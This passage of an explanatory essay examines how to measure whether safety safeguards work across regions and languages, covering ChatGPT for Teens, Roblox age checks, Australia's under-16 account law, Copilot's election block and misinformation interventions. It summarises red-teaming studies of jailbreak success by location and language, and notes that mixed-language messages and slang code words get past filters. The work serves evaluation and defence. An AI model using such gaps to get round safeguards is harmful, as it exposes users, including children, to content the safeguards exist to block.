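For the detector above, this is (0.0139 − 0.01) / (0.40 − 0.01), which correctly gives 10 harmful conversations per 1,000. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. If that rate is really 1.2% and not 1%, the same measured rate implies only about 5 harmful conversations per 1,000.

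In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) used a software judge to measure how often language models comply with harmful requests. The judge scored the most resistant models as complying with 1.8% of plainly worded requests. Pal calculates that if the judge wrongly flagged about 1.8% of harmless replies, all the apparent failures could be the judge's errors. Judges of this kind had a false-positive rate of about 12% on another set of replies. The rate on plain refusals was probably much lower, because they are easier to judge than borderline answers, but nobody had measured it.

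Reviewers have to read random samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations to estimate the error rates, since only the unflagged ones contain the misses. In the example, 1,000 unflagged conversations would include about six harmful ones, so a precise estimate requires reading many thousands. The company should repeat this in launched and waiting regions, both before and after the launch, because the detector's sensitivity can differ by region and period, and particularly by language. Running one fixed version of the detector on stored conversations from both periods takes less work. This removes the effect of detector upgrades, but not the effect of users changing their wording.

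### Known cases and ChatGPT for Teens

Testers who stage a conversation already know whether it should trigger a safeguard, so they can measure sensitivity directly. Suppose they stage 20 crises on ChatGPT accounts linked to a parent and no alert goes out. By the rule of three, the chance of an alert in such conversations is probably below about 15%. Testers don't need a region still waiting for the safeguard, but staged conversations may differ from real ones and can't show how many real teenagers an alert has helped.

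OpenAI's published evaluations for under-18s cover a different part of the system. They test how a model replies to difficult requests when it is supposed to treat the user as a teenager. OpenAI promised to include such tests in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. Torney and Radesky called this the right commitment in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, which Common Sense Media published on the day of the launch, before it had tested the product. They still wanted to know how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age, how many families have linked their accounts, how long alerts take to reach parents, and how often the system fails to send one. Better scores on test prompts would not answer these questions, because they all concern what happens before or after the model replies.

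Teenagers who use ChatGPT without logging in could also make OpenAI's counts overstate the fall in harm. Suppose a tenth of teenagers account for half of all harmful conversations on teen accounts, and they respond to the new limits by having the same conversations logged out. The count for teen accounts would then fall by half, although no harmful conversations had been prevented.

Torney and Radesky raise a subtler problem about emotional dependence. OpenAI's rules forbid the chatbot to encourage it in teenagers, yet a teenager can make the chatbot's tone warmer and more enthusiastic. Each reply could pass a test on its own while the teenager grows attached over weeks of conversation. Measuring that attachment would require following the same teenagers over time, as OpenAI and MIT did with adults in their study of ChatGPT and wellbeing.

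### Roblox's age checks

Roblox is a good case for separating these measures because the company, two regulators and a group of academics have each looked at a different one. In September 2025, Roblox made nine commitments to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. According to eSafety's *Roblox on notice over ongoing concerns about online child grooming*, these included turning off chat for Australian children until they had gone through age estimation, and then preventing those under 16 from chatting with adults.

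In December 2025, Roblox began requiring an age check for chat in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands. Roblox's *Safety Snapshot* noted that 21.4 million users worldwide had already completed the check voluntarily. Software estimates the user's age from a camera image, and users aged 13 and over can show an identity document instead. Roblox then puts each user in one of six age groups and by default lets them chat with their own group and the groups directly above and below it.

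In January 2026, Roblox extended the requirement to the United States and, over the following week, to every other region with chat. In the same announcement, it reported an early result from the first three countries, where more than 50% of daily active users had completed the check.

This figure measures take-up, and higher take-up doesn't necessarily mean more safety. A child who skips the check can't chat at all, so may be better protected than one who completes it. The figure mostly shows how many people wanted to keep chatting. It probably also overstates completion among all users, because a count of daily users gives more weight to people who play often, who have more reason to want chat. Some of those counted may have completed the check before it was compulsory.

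Roblox also told Ofcom that, in laboratory tests, the age estimates for under-18s were wrong by 1.4 years on average. An error of that size could put a 12-year-old in the 13-to-15 group, whose members could chat by default with 16- and 17-year-olds, but it would rarely make a child look like an adult. Laboratory tests don't measure what happens when children try to fool the camera, and some tried to after the launch, according to Engadget's *Roblox vows to make changes*.

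By the end of 2025, Roblox had told eSafety that it had delivered all nine commitments. Bloomberg's *Roblox Under Australian Scrutiny Amid Child-Grooming Concern* (2026) reported that the regulator announced on 9 February 2026 that it would test this directly. That spring, Ofcom asked what difference the age checks had made, and Roblox replied that it was still assessing their overall impact. In June, Roblox introduced new types of account for younger users worldwide, so any later fall in harm could have come from the age checks, the new accounts or something else.

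eSafety's results became public on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Australia secures court-enforceable child safety undertaking from Roblox* (2026). In tests earlier in the year, eSafety had found that adults could send connection requests to young Australian children without a parent's consent. Adults and children could reply to each other's posts on forums outside the games, and anyone on Roblox could see children's profiles and lists of connections.

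These findings concern routes other than chat, so they could be true even if the chat check works perfectly. Someone who measured only adult–child chats could record a large improvement while strangers switched to connection requests and forums. The tests show that such contact was possible, but they don't show how often it happened or whether it had become rarer. eSafety gave no exact dates for the tests, so they may predate Roblox's June changes.

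Roblox said it was already meeting its legal obligations, but agreed to fix these problems within three months and to hire an independent auditor to assess its safety measures, including age estimation. It also promised to make reporting easier and to tell users the outcome of their complaints. If that works, reports from Australian children should rise for a while, which would not by itself show that the other measures had failed.

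Kaushik and Hasan's audit is the closest thing to an independent measurement of what children encounter in Roblox chat. The researchers recorded the chat window in four popular games and used text-recognition software to extract 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. The filter had masked part of about 4% of the messages. They then divided the messages into blocks of 50, and a language model flagged 7,254 of the 38,856 blocks (19%) as unsafe. When the researchers read flagged blocks, they found grooming, sexual content, harassment and requests for personal information that the filter had let through, often because no single message was explicit.

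The 19% is the share of blocks in which the model flagged something as unsafe, before people had checked them, so it is not a rate of harm. The researchers read only until they stopped finding new kinds of violation. They recorded only public servers, so the data exclude private conversations.

The recordings date from 2024 and 2025, before the age checks became global, and the audit tests the chat filter, not the checks. It can still serve as a baseline for judging the checks. If the researchers recorded the same games again and applied the same model, they could see whether unsafe blocks had become rarer. But they would have to pass an age check themselves, and would then presumably see only the chat open to their own age group.

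If Roblox examines the weeks when only three countries required the check, New Zealand may be more useful than Australia, where a much larger change took effect in the same month.

### Australia's under-16 account restrictions

On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The regulator considered ten services to be covered, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram. The law applied to the whole country at once, so there was no Australian region without it to compare against. But an evaluation was planned, and researchers collected baseline data before the law took effect, a combination most company rollouts lack.

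In November and December 2025, eSafety surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each with a parent. It surveyed about a quarter of them again in March and April 2026. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports the results for the 803 who were still under 16:

| Share of children aged 10 to 15 | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
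| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Had used Pinterest, which eSafety had not listed as restricted | 16.6% | 21.8% |

Half of the children who still had accounts (50.2%) said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said it had guessed their age wrong. Children used messaging apps and online games more often than before. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that their use of AI chatbots did not change significantly. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing.

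The wellbeing result is weak evidence about whether leaving social media helps a child, because the share of children with accounts fell by only about 10 percentage points. The smallest significant change eSafety found in any average score was 0.09 standard deviations. If only the children who left benefited, their wellbeing would have had to improve by almost 0.9 standard deviations to move the average that much. That is about ten times the estimated effect of Facebook's arrival at American colleges. eSafety concludes that it can't yet assess the law's intended outcomes, because the conditions for them do not exist.

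Part of the reported fall in accounts may be due to measurement error. Children reported their own accounts, sometimes perhaps with a parent in the room, to a survey run by the regulator that enforces the law. Children face no penalty for keeping an account, but some may have become less willing to admit to having one. If one in ten account holders hid their account at the second survey and none did at the first, the true share of children with accounts at the second survey was about 47%, and almost half of the reported fall was not real.

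Parents' answers have become less reliable too. The share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. A study that relied on parents' reports would therefore have detected about 77% of this use before the law and 67% afterwards. Measured use would have dropped by 13% even if no child had changed their behaviour.

### An evaluation without a waiting region

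eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026), which sets out the study's methods, acknowledges that nobody under 16 in Australia can serve as an untreated comparison. The researchers will therefore follow the same children for two years and compare those who lost their accounts and stayed off with those who did not. They will also look for agreement between surveys, interviews, phone data, and school and health records.

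Following the same children removes fixed differences between them, but not the effects of getting older. A 13-year-old at the baseline will be 15 at the last survey and would probably use social media more by then whatever the law. Analysts can adjust for this by comparing 13-year-olds in late 2026 with different 13-year-olds in late 2025. Both groups are also surveyed in the same season, whereas the first follow-up compared the weeks before the summer holidays with the autumn. This comparison still can't separate the law's effect from the effects of anything else that changed for all young Australians during the year.

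Comparing children who adhere to the restrictions with those who don't again means comparing unequal groups. Children who give up their accounts may have stricter parents, or may never have cared much for social media, and either could affect their wellbeing. eSafety says such comparisons can't fully rule out other explanations.

Platforms enforced the law unevenly, which might allow a fairer test. The share of children with a YouTube account fell from 33.2% to 23.3%, while the share with an Instagram account fell only from 21.6% to 19.3%. Researchers could compare children by the platforms they used before the law, whatever they did afterwards, because children had no influence over how firmly each platform would enforce the law. The result would be credible only if the wellbeing of YouTube and Instagram users would have changed in the same way without the law.

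Sixteen-year-olds are another possible comparison group, since they live in the same country and the law does not restrict them. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of 408 adolescents, included some. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), daily use was stable at ages 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among over-16s. If use at 14 and 15 would also have risen without the law, the law reduced it by more than the slight fall suggests. But older teenagers may follow a different trend, and the law can affect them through younger friends who leave a platform or borrow an account.

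eSafety's follow-up survey included 218 young people who were 16 or older, but its first report leaves them out. Its later reports could use them in the same way.

The phone data and official records will be of limited help. Of 3,036 children eligible to have their phone use recorded, 318 installed the app, and only 127 were still taking part at the end of May 2026. The app does not record which sites a child visits in a browser, so it would miss a child who deleted the TikTok app and watched TikTok in a browser instead. Only 283 families completed the forms for linking health records. National health statistics, which eSafety also hopes to use, would cover far more children, but they can't show which children lost an account.

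eSafety expects about half of the survey's participants to drop out at each wave, leaving roughly 450 to 560 children at the end. Losing children who became unhappy after the baseline creates a false improvement, because the survey never records their decline. Losing children who were already unhappy does not by itself have this effect, because the survey compares the same children at both dates.

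*Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes another study with no untreated group. The researchers planned a baseline in the weeks before the law and follow-ups after 6, 12 and 18 months. Participants upload screenshots of the screen time their phones have recorded, so the study doesn't rely on their memory of it. The researchers call the design an interrupted time series, which compares the trend after a change with the trend before it. But they measure each child only once before the law, so they can't see whether that child's mental health was already getting better or worse.

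For these reasons, eSafety expects its findings to be "stronger evidence of contribution than definitive evidence of attribution". By contribution it means that the changes fit how the law is supposed to work: platforms remove accounts, children spend less time on the platforms and see less harmful content, and their wellbeing then improves. The law would be an unlikely cause if wellbeing rose while children kept their accounts. Evidence that each step followed the one before would make the case for the law much stronger, though a school phone ban or a new mental health programme could still explain part of the improvement.

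Other countries could measure changes in harm better than Australia has. Xinhua lists Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye among those moving towards similar laws. If researchers there ask children eSafety's questions before their own laws take effect, they will have a baseline, and Australia will have a waiting region to compare itself with.

### Sending the same prompts from several places

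Surveys of users mix the effect of a safeguard with differences between the people who answer. Outside auditors of a chatbot can avoid this by sending identical prompts from several places and comparing the replies. If a company says a safeguard is active in Germany but not in Japan, the same request should get different treatment in Berlin and Tokyo. This method tests whether the safeguard runs and what it blocks, without relying on the company's data.

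Pal's study shows how hard it is to interpret a result of "no difference". It tested whether apparent location changes the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It did not test a regional safeguard. Pal sent the same English jailbreaks to four models through VPN servers in Tokyo, Mumbai, San Francisco, Moscow and Berlin, with three runs from each city at different hours.

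For the three models with results from all five cities, the differences between cities were no larger than chance would produce. DeepSeek-V3, for example, complied with between 10.4% and 14.6% of the prompts, depending on the city. Moscow had the highest rate for all three models. If location made no difference, the same city would have the highest rate for all three 4% of the time, but Pal noticed the pattern only after seeing the data and does not treat it as an effect of location.

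The study could have missed a real difference of moderate size. With σ as the standard error of one city's rate, the smallest shift in a single city that it had an 80% chance of detecting was

2.8 × σ × √(1 + 1/4).

The 1/4 appears because the auditor compares one city with the average of four others. With about 400 replies per city, σ was between 1.6 and 2.5 points, so the smallest detectable shift was about 5 to 8 points, depending on the model. If a safeguard launched in one of the cities had cut DeepSeek-V3's failures there from 12% to 8%, it would have prevented a third of them, but this test would probably not have detected the change. Four times as many replies would halve the smallest detectable shift. Comparing the cities prompt by prompt, which Pal suggests as the next step, would also help, because some prompts succeed far more often than others in every city.

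A larger problem is that the companies running the models may never have seen the location. Pal reached the three models through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes each request on to a provider. OpenRouter does not document whether it forwards the user's location. If it does not, the five requests in the test would have looked alike to the provider. The results support the claim that location makes no large difference through this gateway, but they are weak evidence about people who use a chatbot directly.

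Of the four models, Pal contacted only Gemini 2.5 Pro directly. Google does not offer the free version in Germany, and the model was unavailable from Berlin, which suggests that Google's system did respond to the apparent location. Connections from Moscow were unreliable, which left three cities with rates of 8.8%, 9.4% and 10.1%. These rates are very similar, but three cities are too few to support a general conclusion.

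An auditor of a regional safeguard should therefore include such a check by also requesting something known to differ between the regions. If the responses to that request are the same everywhere, the service is not detecting the intended location, and the other results are uninformative. The auditor should also test the ordinary app, since a company may apply a safeguard there but not to requests from developers' software. The company may also apply the safeguard based on the country where an account is registered, in which case using a VPN would make no difference.

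Pal kept the language constant to isolate the effect of location. Lipphardt and colleagues, whose earlier study Pal discusses, collected about 700,000 replies from 15 models and found that moderation of sensitive topics differed by up to 60% between locations. But they varied the language of the prompts along with the location, so language may explain some of that difference.

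## Transfer to other languages and cultures

A company with good results from an English-speaking region may want to launch the same safeguard in Greece. It then has to ask whether the software works as well in Greek, and whether people in Greece respond to it as people in the first region did. A crisis notice could fail because the classifier doesn't recognise distress in Greek. A better classifier would fix that, but it wouldn't help if the notice appeared at the right time and teenagers ignored it.

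### Copilot's election block in ten languages

Pal's study kept the language of the prompts constant and varied the location, while an audit of Microsoft's chatbot Copilot did the reverse. In spring 2024, researchers and a Dutch television programme found that Copilot would help plan propaganda for the European Parliament election, and Microsoft promised safeguards. From about May, Copilot refused many election questions with a message saying it couldn't respond to the topic. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this message appeared in ten languages.

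The researchers wrote 100 questions that a voter might ask, half about the European election of June 2024 and half about the American presidential election that November. They translated the questions into nine other languages with Google Translate, and native speakers checked the translations. They then used software to ask Copilot each question twice in every language, for a total of 2,000 queries, using Dutch IP addresses where possible.

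For questions about the European election, the block appeared 93% of the time in English and 23% of the time in Greek. For the American election, the rates ranged from 96% in English to 20% in German. Chance can't explain gaps this large, because a rate based on 50 questions has a margin of error of at most 14 percentage points, even if asking each question twice added no information.

Languages with fewer speakers tended to have lower rates, but German was below Polish, so a shortage of data does not fully explain the differences. Stanusch and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was missing data, a technical oversight or a decision by Microsoft. In Dutch, the block caught 45% of questions about the American election but only 25% of nearly identical ones about the European election. That difference of 8 queries out of 40 could be luck, but a separate test that swapped election keywords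 within otherwise identical questions found a larger difference in Dutch, 74% against 39%. The block may have relied partly on a list of terms that was more complete for American politics.

A company could therefore have correctly counted the Netherlands as a launched region even though the block missed most election questions asked in Dutch. If Dutch users asked a tenth of their election questions in English, with 93% blocked, and the rest in Dutch, with 28% blocked as in the audit, the block would catch only about 35% of their questions.

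A high blocking rate doesn't show that voters were better informed, since the block also withheld correct answers to harmless questions. Stanusch and colleagues still prefer strict blocking, because chatbots make mistakes about elections. ChatGPT, which blocked very little, produced the false claim that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory.

Three months later, the researchers repeated 50 of the European questions by hand in English, Polish, Dutch and Romanian. The rate had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish, and was now roughly 30% in all four languages. The gap between languages had closed because English speakers had lost most of their protection, so tracking only the gap would have suggested a great improvement. The researchers discovered the change by chance. An audit of a chatbot can go out of date within months, so a company that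 relies on one should repeat it after each update.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI safety institutes have tested whether models themselves, rather than added blocks like Copilot's, are as safe in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and several other governments. They tested two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Human reviewers decided whether each reply was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

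On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. Japanese and Korean both have plenty of text online, so a company can't assume that a language is safe because it does.

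English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, it trailed the best other language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. The two models also differed by up to 31 points in Kiswahili, so even a careful result for one model is weak evidence about another.

These gaps are much smaller than Copilot's 70-point gap, probably because the institutes tested habits that models had learned in training, some of which carry over between languages, while Microsoft had added its block on top of the model. If so, an added filter needs more testing in each language than the model does. Many of the safeguards that companies launch region by region, such as crisis classifiers, are added filters.

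The exact rates are dated, because *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, appeared in February 2025 and companies have since released far stronger models. But the problem is older than that report and has persisted. *All Languages Matter* (2023) found that ChatGPT gave more unsafe replies in other languages than in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a review of nearly 300 publications that found a persistent and growing language gap in safety research. That review measured how much attention researchers give to each language, not how safe the models are. Models may be safer or more dangerous in an untested language than people expect.

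### Why results differ between languages

Safety training teaches a model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, mostly using English examples. *MPO* (2025) measured how strongly three models held this preference in six languages, using 100 translated pairs of answers to safety questions. The preference was clearly weaker in languages with less training data, and its strength in each language roughly indicated how well the model resisted harmful requests there. More or better training examples in the weaker languages should therefore help.

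People also mix languages. A teenager in Mumbai might begin a message in Hindi and finish it in English, or write Hindi in the Latin alphabet. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* quotes a 2026 study by Banerjee and colleagues as finding that safety guardrails "weaken sharply" on such writing. A company's classifier could do well in separate tests in Hindi and English and still miss many of this teenager's messages.

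Local slang creates a similar difficulty. Roblox players used code words to get around the platform's filter even in English, and every language has its own. Translating an English test into Greek produces textbook Greek, so a classifier may score well on the test but misclassify messages written in teenage slang.

Translation can also make a test harder or easier than the original. Vij and colleagues found that leaving English names in translated prompts made the prompts mixed-language. Machine translation into Cantonese repeatedly produced Mandarin, and a native speaker had to correct it heavily. A gap between English and Cantonese results could therefore come from a poor translation rather than a poor safeguard.

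When a model handles a language badly, it is hard to say what counts as a failure. One model, asked in Telugu whether a named man was someone's parent, replied with a mostly incomprehensible passage about a film star. The reply neither refused nor revealed private information. It would fail a test that treats every non-refusal as unsafe but pass one that looks only for harmful content. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that safety tests often confuse danger with bad grammar in this way. A model can also become more dangerous in Telugu as its Telugu improves, because its harmful answers become usable.

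Even fluent reviewers may disagree about what is harmful. The Canadian team translated its prompts for Hong Kong readers but judged the replies by the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some requests meant to be malicious turned out to be legal there. Models also often avoided blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a blunt refusal would seem rude. Software that counts phrases such as "I can't help with that" would miss many polite refusals.

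Software judges also make errors, and they make more in some languages than in others. In the joint exercise, a language model acting as judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on less than 5% in four of the ten languages. In the most common disagreement, the judge accepted a reply that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. The 18.9% rate is larger than any gap the exercise found between English and another language, so the judge's errors alone could create or hide such a gap.

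### Whether people respond in the same way

Even if the software works equally well everywhere, people may not respond to it equally. Experiments in several countries can test this, and the best available ones concern misinformation rather than chatbots. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (2020), Guess and another group of colleagues tested Facebook's tips for spotting false news, which the company had shown to users in 14 countries. Americans saw ten tips and Indians saw six. Participants then rated the accuracy of headlines on a four-point scale.

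| Sample | False headlines | Mainstream headlines | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.196 | −0.046 | +0.146 |
| India, online | −0.126 | −0.071 | +0.063 |
| India, mostly rural, face to face | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

A larger gap means people are better at telling false headlines from real ones. In the online Indian sample, the gap grew by less than half as much as in the United States. But the Indian participants started with a smaller gap, so their improvement in percentage terms was 17.3%, about two-thirds of the American 26.5%. As with difference-in-differences, how well the result transfers depends partly on whether the change is measured in absolute or percentage terms.

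Much of the remaining difference may be due to how many people absorbed the tips. Afterwards, 66% of the Americans answered questions about the tips correctly, but only 28% of the online Indians did. Dividing each effect by the share who absorbed the tips gives 0.22 in both countries. So among people who absorbed them, the tips may have helped Indians as much as Americans. If so, clearer wording or a better translation could raise the effect in India.

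This calculation assumes the tips did nothing for people who got any of the questions wrong. Some of those people probably learned something, and since they made up most of the Indian sample, the Indian figure is likely too high. It is also imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.05 to 0.39. After about three weeks, the effect in the United States had shrunk to a third of its original size, and the researchers could no longer detect it in India.

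The rural result is the most worrying for a company that tests its safeguards on ordinary internet users. The Indian online sample was highly educated, while people in the rural sample used social media far less. An average for "India" would hide the difference between these two groups, which may matter more than the difference between the American and Indian online samples.

### Inoculation games in India

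A second group of experiments tested "inoculation" games, which expose players to weak doses of misinformation and are meant to make them more resistant to it. Harjani, Basol and colleagues (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Against Misinformation in India*, made a game about WhatsApp groups and tested it with 757 people in rural India. Players became no better at judging whether WhatsApp conversations were reliable, and no less willing to share false information.

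Panizza, Camminga and colleagues (2025) discuss several possible reasons in *Adopt a cultural-historical perspective to adapt misinformation interventions*. The researchers went door to door and handed people phones or tablets in areas where only about a quarter of households are digitally literate, so some players may have struggled with the device. But the results were no better among players who entered the game's password correctly, which suggests that unfamiliar devices weren't the main problem.

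Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* provides similar evidence. It tested an hour of face-to-face training with 1,224 participants during India's 2019 elections. The training didn't require anyone to use an unfamiliar device, and Panizza and colleagues list it among the interventions that had no effect.

Their explanation is that such training relies on a habit of reasoning about abstract claims, which people learn mainly through formal schooling. This fits the failures in rural areas, but none of these experiments tested it directly, and schooling is also correlated with income, internet use and the kind of news people see. A mock radio broadcast did reduce support for vigilante violence in India and Pakistan. It copied a format that people already trusted instead of teaching them to analyse messages.

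A simpler explanation is that inoculation games may not work very well anywhere. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, studied the best-known one, Bad News, which more than a million people have played. In most earlier experiments, nearly all with Western participants, the game made people more suspicious of headlines in general but no better at telling true from false. A few found small improvements.

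The exception was an Indian study in which 1,002 adults from universities improved by 0.45 standard deviations. But they all saw the same set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indians and reversed the order of the sets for about half of them. They found no improvement, although the study had a 95% chance of detecting one of 0.30 standard deviations. Their participants spoke fluent English and most had postgraduate degrees, so rural schooling can't explain the result.

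The two Indian studies of Bad News therefore give opposite impressions of how well the game transfers, and the difference may come from the order of the headlines rather than anything about India. A company should check that a safeguard really worked at home before it blames culture for a failure abroad.

Adapting an intervention to local culture is sensible but doesn't guarantee success. *Countering Misinformation in India through Prebunking* describes five humorous videos starring a well-known Indian influencer, about tricks common on Indian social media. Across several studies, including one on YouTube with 129,710 participants, the videos produced some significant improvements, but not consistently.

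### Accuracy prompts in 16 countries

Arechar, Allen and colleagues made the widest comparison in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*. They showed 34,286 social media users true and false headlines about COVID-19, drawn from the same list of 45 in every country. Before deciding which headlines they would share, some users rated the accuracy of one unrelated headline, which was meant to remind them that accuracy matters. Others read four of Facebook's tips, and a comparison group did neither.

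On average, the accuracy prompt improved the quality of what people were willing to share about twice as much as the tips did, but only the prompt's effect varied significantly between countries. A company that relied on one country's results might choose the prompt and find it less effective in the next country. Users everywhere rated the tips as more helpful, so asking which feature they preferred would not have identified the stronger one.

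Arechar and colleagues think the prompt's effect varied because a reminder about accuracy can help only people who could recognise a false headline but don't stop to think before sharing it. In each country, they measured how much better people were at judging accuracy than at choosing what to share. The prompt worked better where this difference was larger, with a correlation of 0.76. It also worked better in richer countries and in those with more open political systems, where the difference tended to be larger.

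Part of that correlation is built into the calculation, because both measures use the comparison group's sharing scores. If that group had unusually poor sharing scores by chance in one country, both the difference there and the effect of the prompt would look larger. Results for individual headlines don't have this problem, and they support the same explanation: the less accurate people thought a headline was, the more the prompt reduced sharing of it, with a correlation of 0.91.

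This kind of result is more useful to a company than a list of countries where the prompt worked. Before launching in a seventeenth country, the company could run a short survey of how well people there judge the accuracy of headlines and how carefully they share them. If people can't tell which headlines are false, a reminder to think about accuracy probably won't help.

The samples limit the conclusion. Arechar and colleagues matched each country's age and sex distribution, but they recruited online, and in some countries their participants were better educated than the general population. The tips' consistent effect across 16 countries, including India, doesn't contradict their failure in rural India, because most people there were outside the group the researchers sampled.

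### Predicting an effect by reweighting

When the effect differs between kinds of people, an analyst can sometimes predict it in a new region by changing the weights. This is the simplest form of transport, using a result from one population to predict the effect in another. The formula is

effect in the target region = Σ τ(x) P*(x),

where x is a type of person, τ(x) is the effect measured for that type in the launched region, and P*(x) is that type's share of the target region's population.

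Suppose a safeguard cuts harm by 30% among people who use English and by 5% among everyone else. In a launched region where 90% of users write in English, the overall reduction is

0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 5% = 27.5%.

In a target region where 20% write in English, it is

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

A company that advertised the 27.5% figure in the second region would overstate the effect almost threefold, even though every number from the first region was correct.

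Because these effects are percentages of harm, weighting them by numbers of users also assumes that the average user in each group would suffer the same amount of harm without the safeguard. If users of other languages suffer twice as much, English users account for only a ninth of all harm in the target region, and the safeguard reduces overall harm by about 8%.

The prediction is also much less precise than the original result. If the 30% estimate has a standard error of 2 points, the 5% estimate would have one of about 6 points, because it is based on a ninth as many people. This has little effect on the overall estimate in the launched region, where the second group has little weight and the margin of error is about 4 points. In the target region, the second group has most of the weight, so the margin grows to more than 9 points. The company should expect a reduction between 1% and 19%.

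*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) sets out the three conditions for this kind of prediction. First, the original study must be sound, so that τ(x) is a real effect and not the result of a confounder. Second, every type of person in the target region must also appear in the launched region, a condition called external overlap. Third, people of the same type must respond the same way on average in both places, which Allcott calls external unconfoundedness.

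If no one in the launched region writes in Greek, the data contain no evidence of the safeguard's effect in Greek, and reweighting them cannot provide any. Grouping Greek with "other languages" only hides this gap. If most "other" users in the launched region write in Spanish, the analyst is assuming that the safeguard works as well in Greek as in Spanish. The Copilot audit shows how wrong such an assumption can be.

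Reweighting also fails when a safeguard's effect depends on a feature of the whole region. A Spanish speaker in Texas and one in Mexico may get the same crisis notice but have very different helplines to call. Matching them by language, age and sex doesn't remove that difference. If all the launched regions have good helplines, the company can't learn from them how much the notice's effect depends on helpline quality.

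### Why early sites can overstate later effects

Allcott tested this kind of prediction on trials run by the American company Opower. It worked with electricity suppliers to send households letters that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to save. By February 2013, Opower had run 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten, with about 508,000 households, to predict the average saving in the other 101.

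The letters cut electricity use by about 1.7% in the first ten trials, but by an average of only 1.26% in the later ones. Reweighting the early households to resemble the later ones still predicted a cut of 1.67%. A second adjustment method predicted 1.92%, which was less accurate than using the unadjusted early result. It went wrong because homes with electric heating had saved more in the early trials, and the later sites had three times as many of them. The adjustment therefore raised the prediction, while other differences that the data didn't capture lowered the true effect.

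Allcott calculates that in a national programme these seemingly small errors would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. Sites where Allcott predicted larger savings did not tend to achieve larger savings.

The early sites were unusual in ways that made the letters work better. Suppliers in richer and more environmentally minded areas were keener to join, and their customers responded more strongly. Many suppliers began with the households that used the most electricity, which had more to save, and added others later. Investor-owned suppliers tended to join late and got smaller savings, perhaps because their customers took less notice of them. Allcott calls the resulting error site selection bias. It occurred even though all 111 trials were properly randomised.

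How companies choose launch regions, such as by starting with English speakers, could have the same effect. The bias can also go the other way, because a region where people are eager to try a new safeguard may already have several others, leaving less harm for the new one to prevent.

More trials make the estimate of the average effect more precise, but the effect still varies between places. Savings in the 111 trials ranged from 0.50% to 2.63%, a far wider spread than chance would produce. The estimated average saving, 1.31%, is very precise, but even if the next site resembles the earlier ones, its effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.1%. A company's published margin of error for a safeguard usually describes the average effect in the regions that already have it. The margin for the next region is wider, and the company can't estimate it from a single launch.

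However, Allcott found that in this programme, a randomised trial at another site gave a better prediction, on average, than a before-and-after comparison at the same site. A biased local estimate can be worse than a good estimate from somewhere else. A regulator in Greece might therefore learn more from a randomised trial in Portugal than from a count of Greek incidents before and after the launch.

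### When a company can extend a result without a new test of harm

A company does not have to measure harm again in every country, but it does need local evidence about the steps that could fail. The classifier is the easiest part to check. Native speakers could write several hundred test messages in the target language, including slang and mixed-language messages, and the company could count how many of the staged crises the classifier catches. If it catches 180 of 200 in Greek, its sensitivity is about 90%, plus or minus 4 percentage points. A company can run this test before launch, without withholding protection from any teenagers.

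A small pilot can then show whether people notice and understand the safeguard. If researchers had first asked a few hundred Indians what the Facebook tips meant, they would have seen that most had not absorbed them, and could have predicted a weaker effect. For a crisis notice, the company could measure how many people read it, understand it and contact the helpline. It would also have to check that the helpline answers in those people's language.

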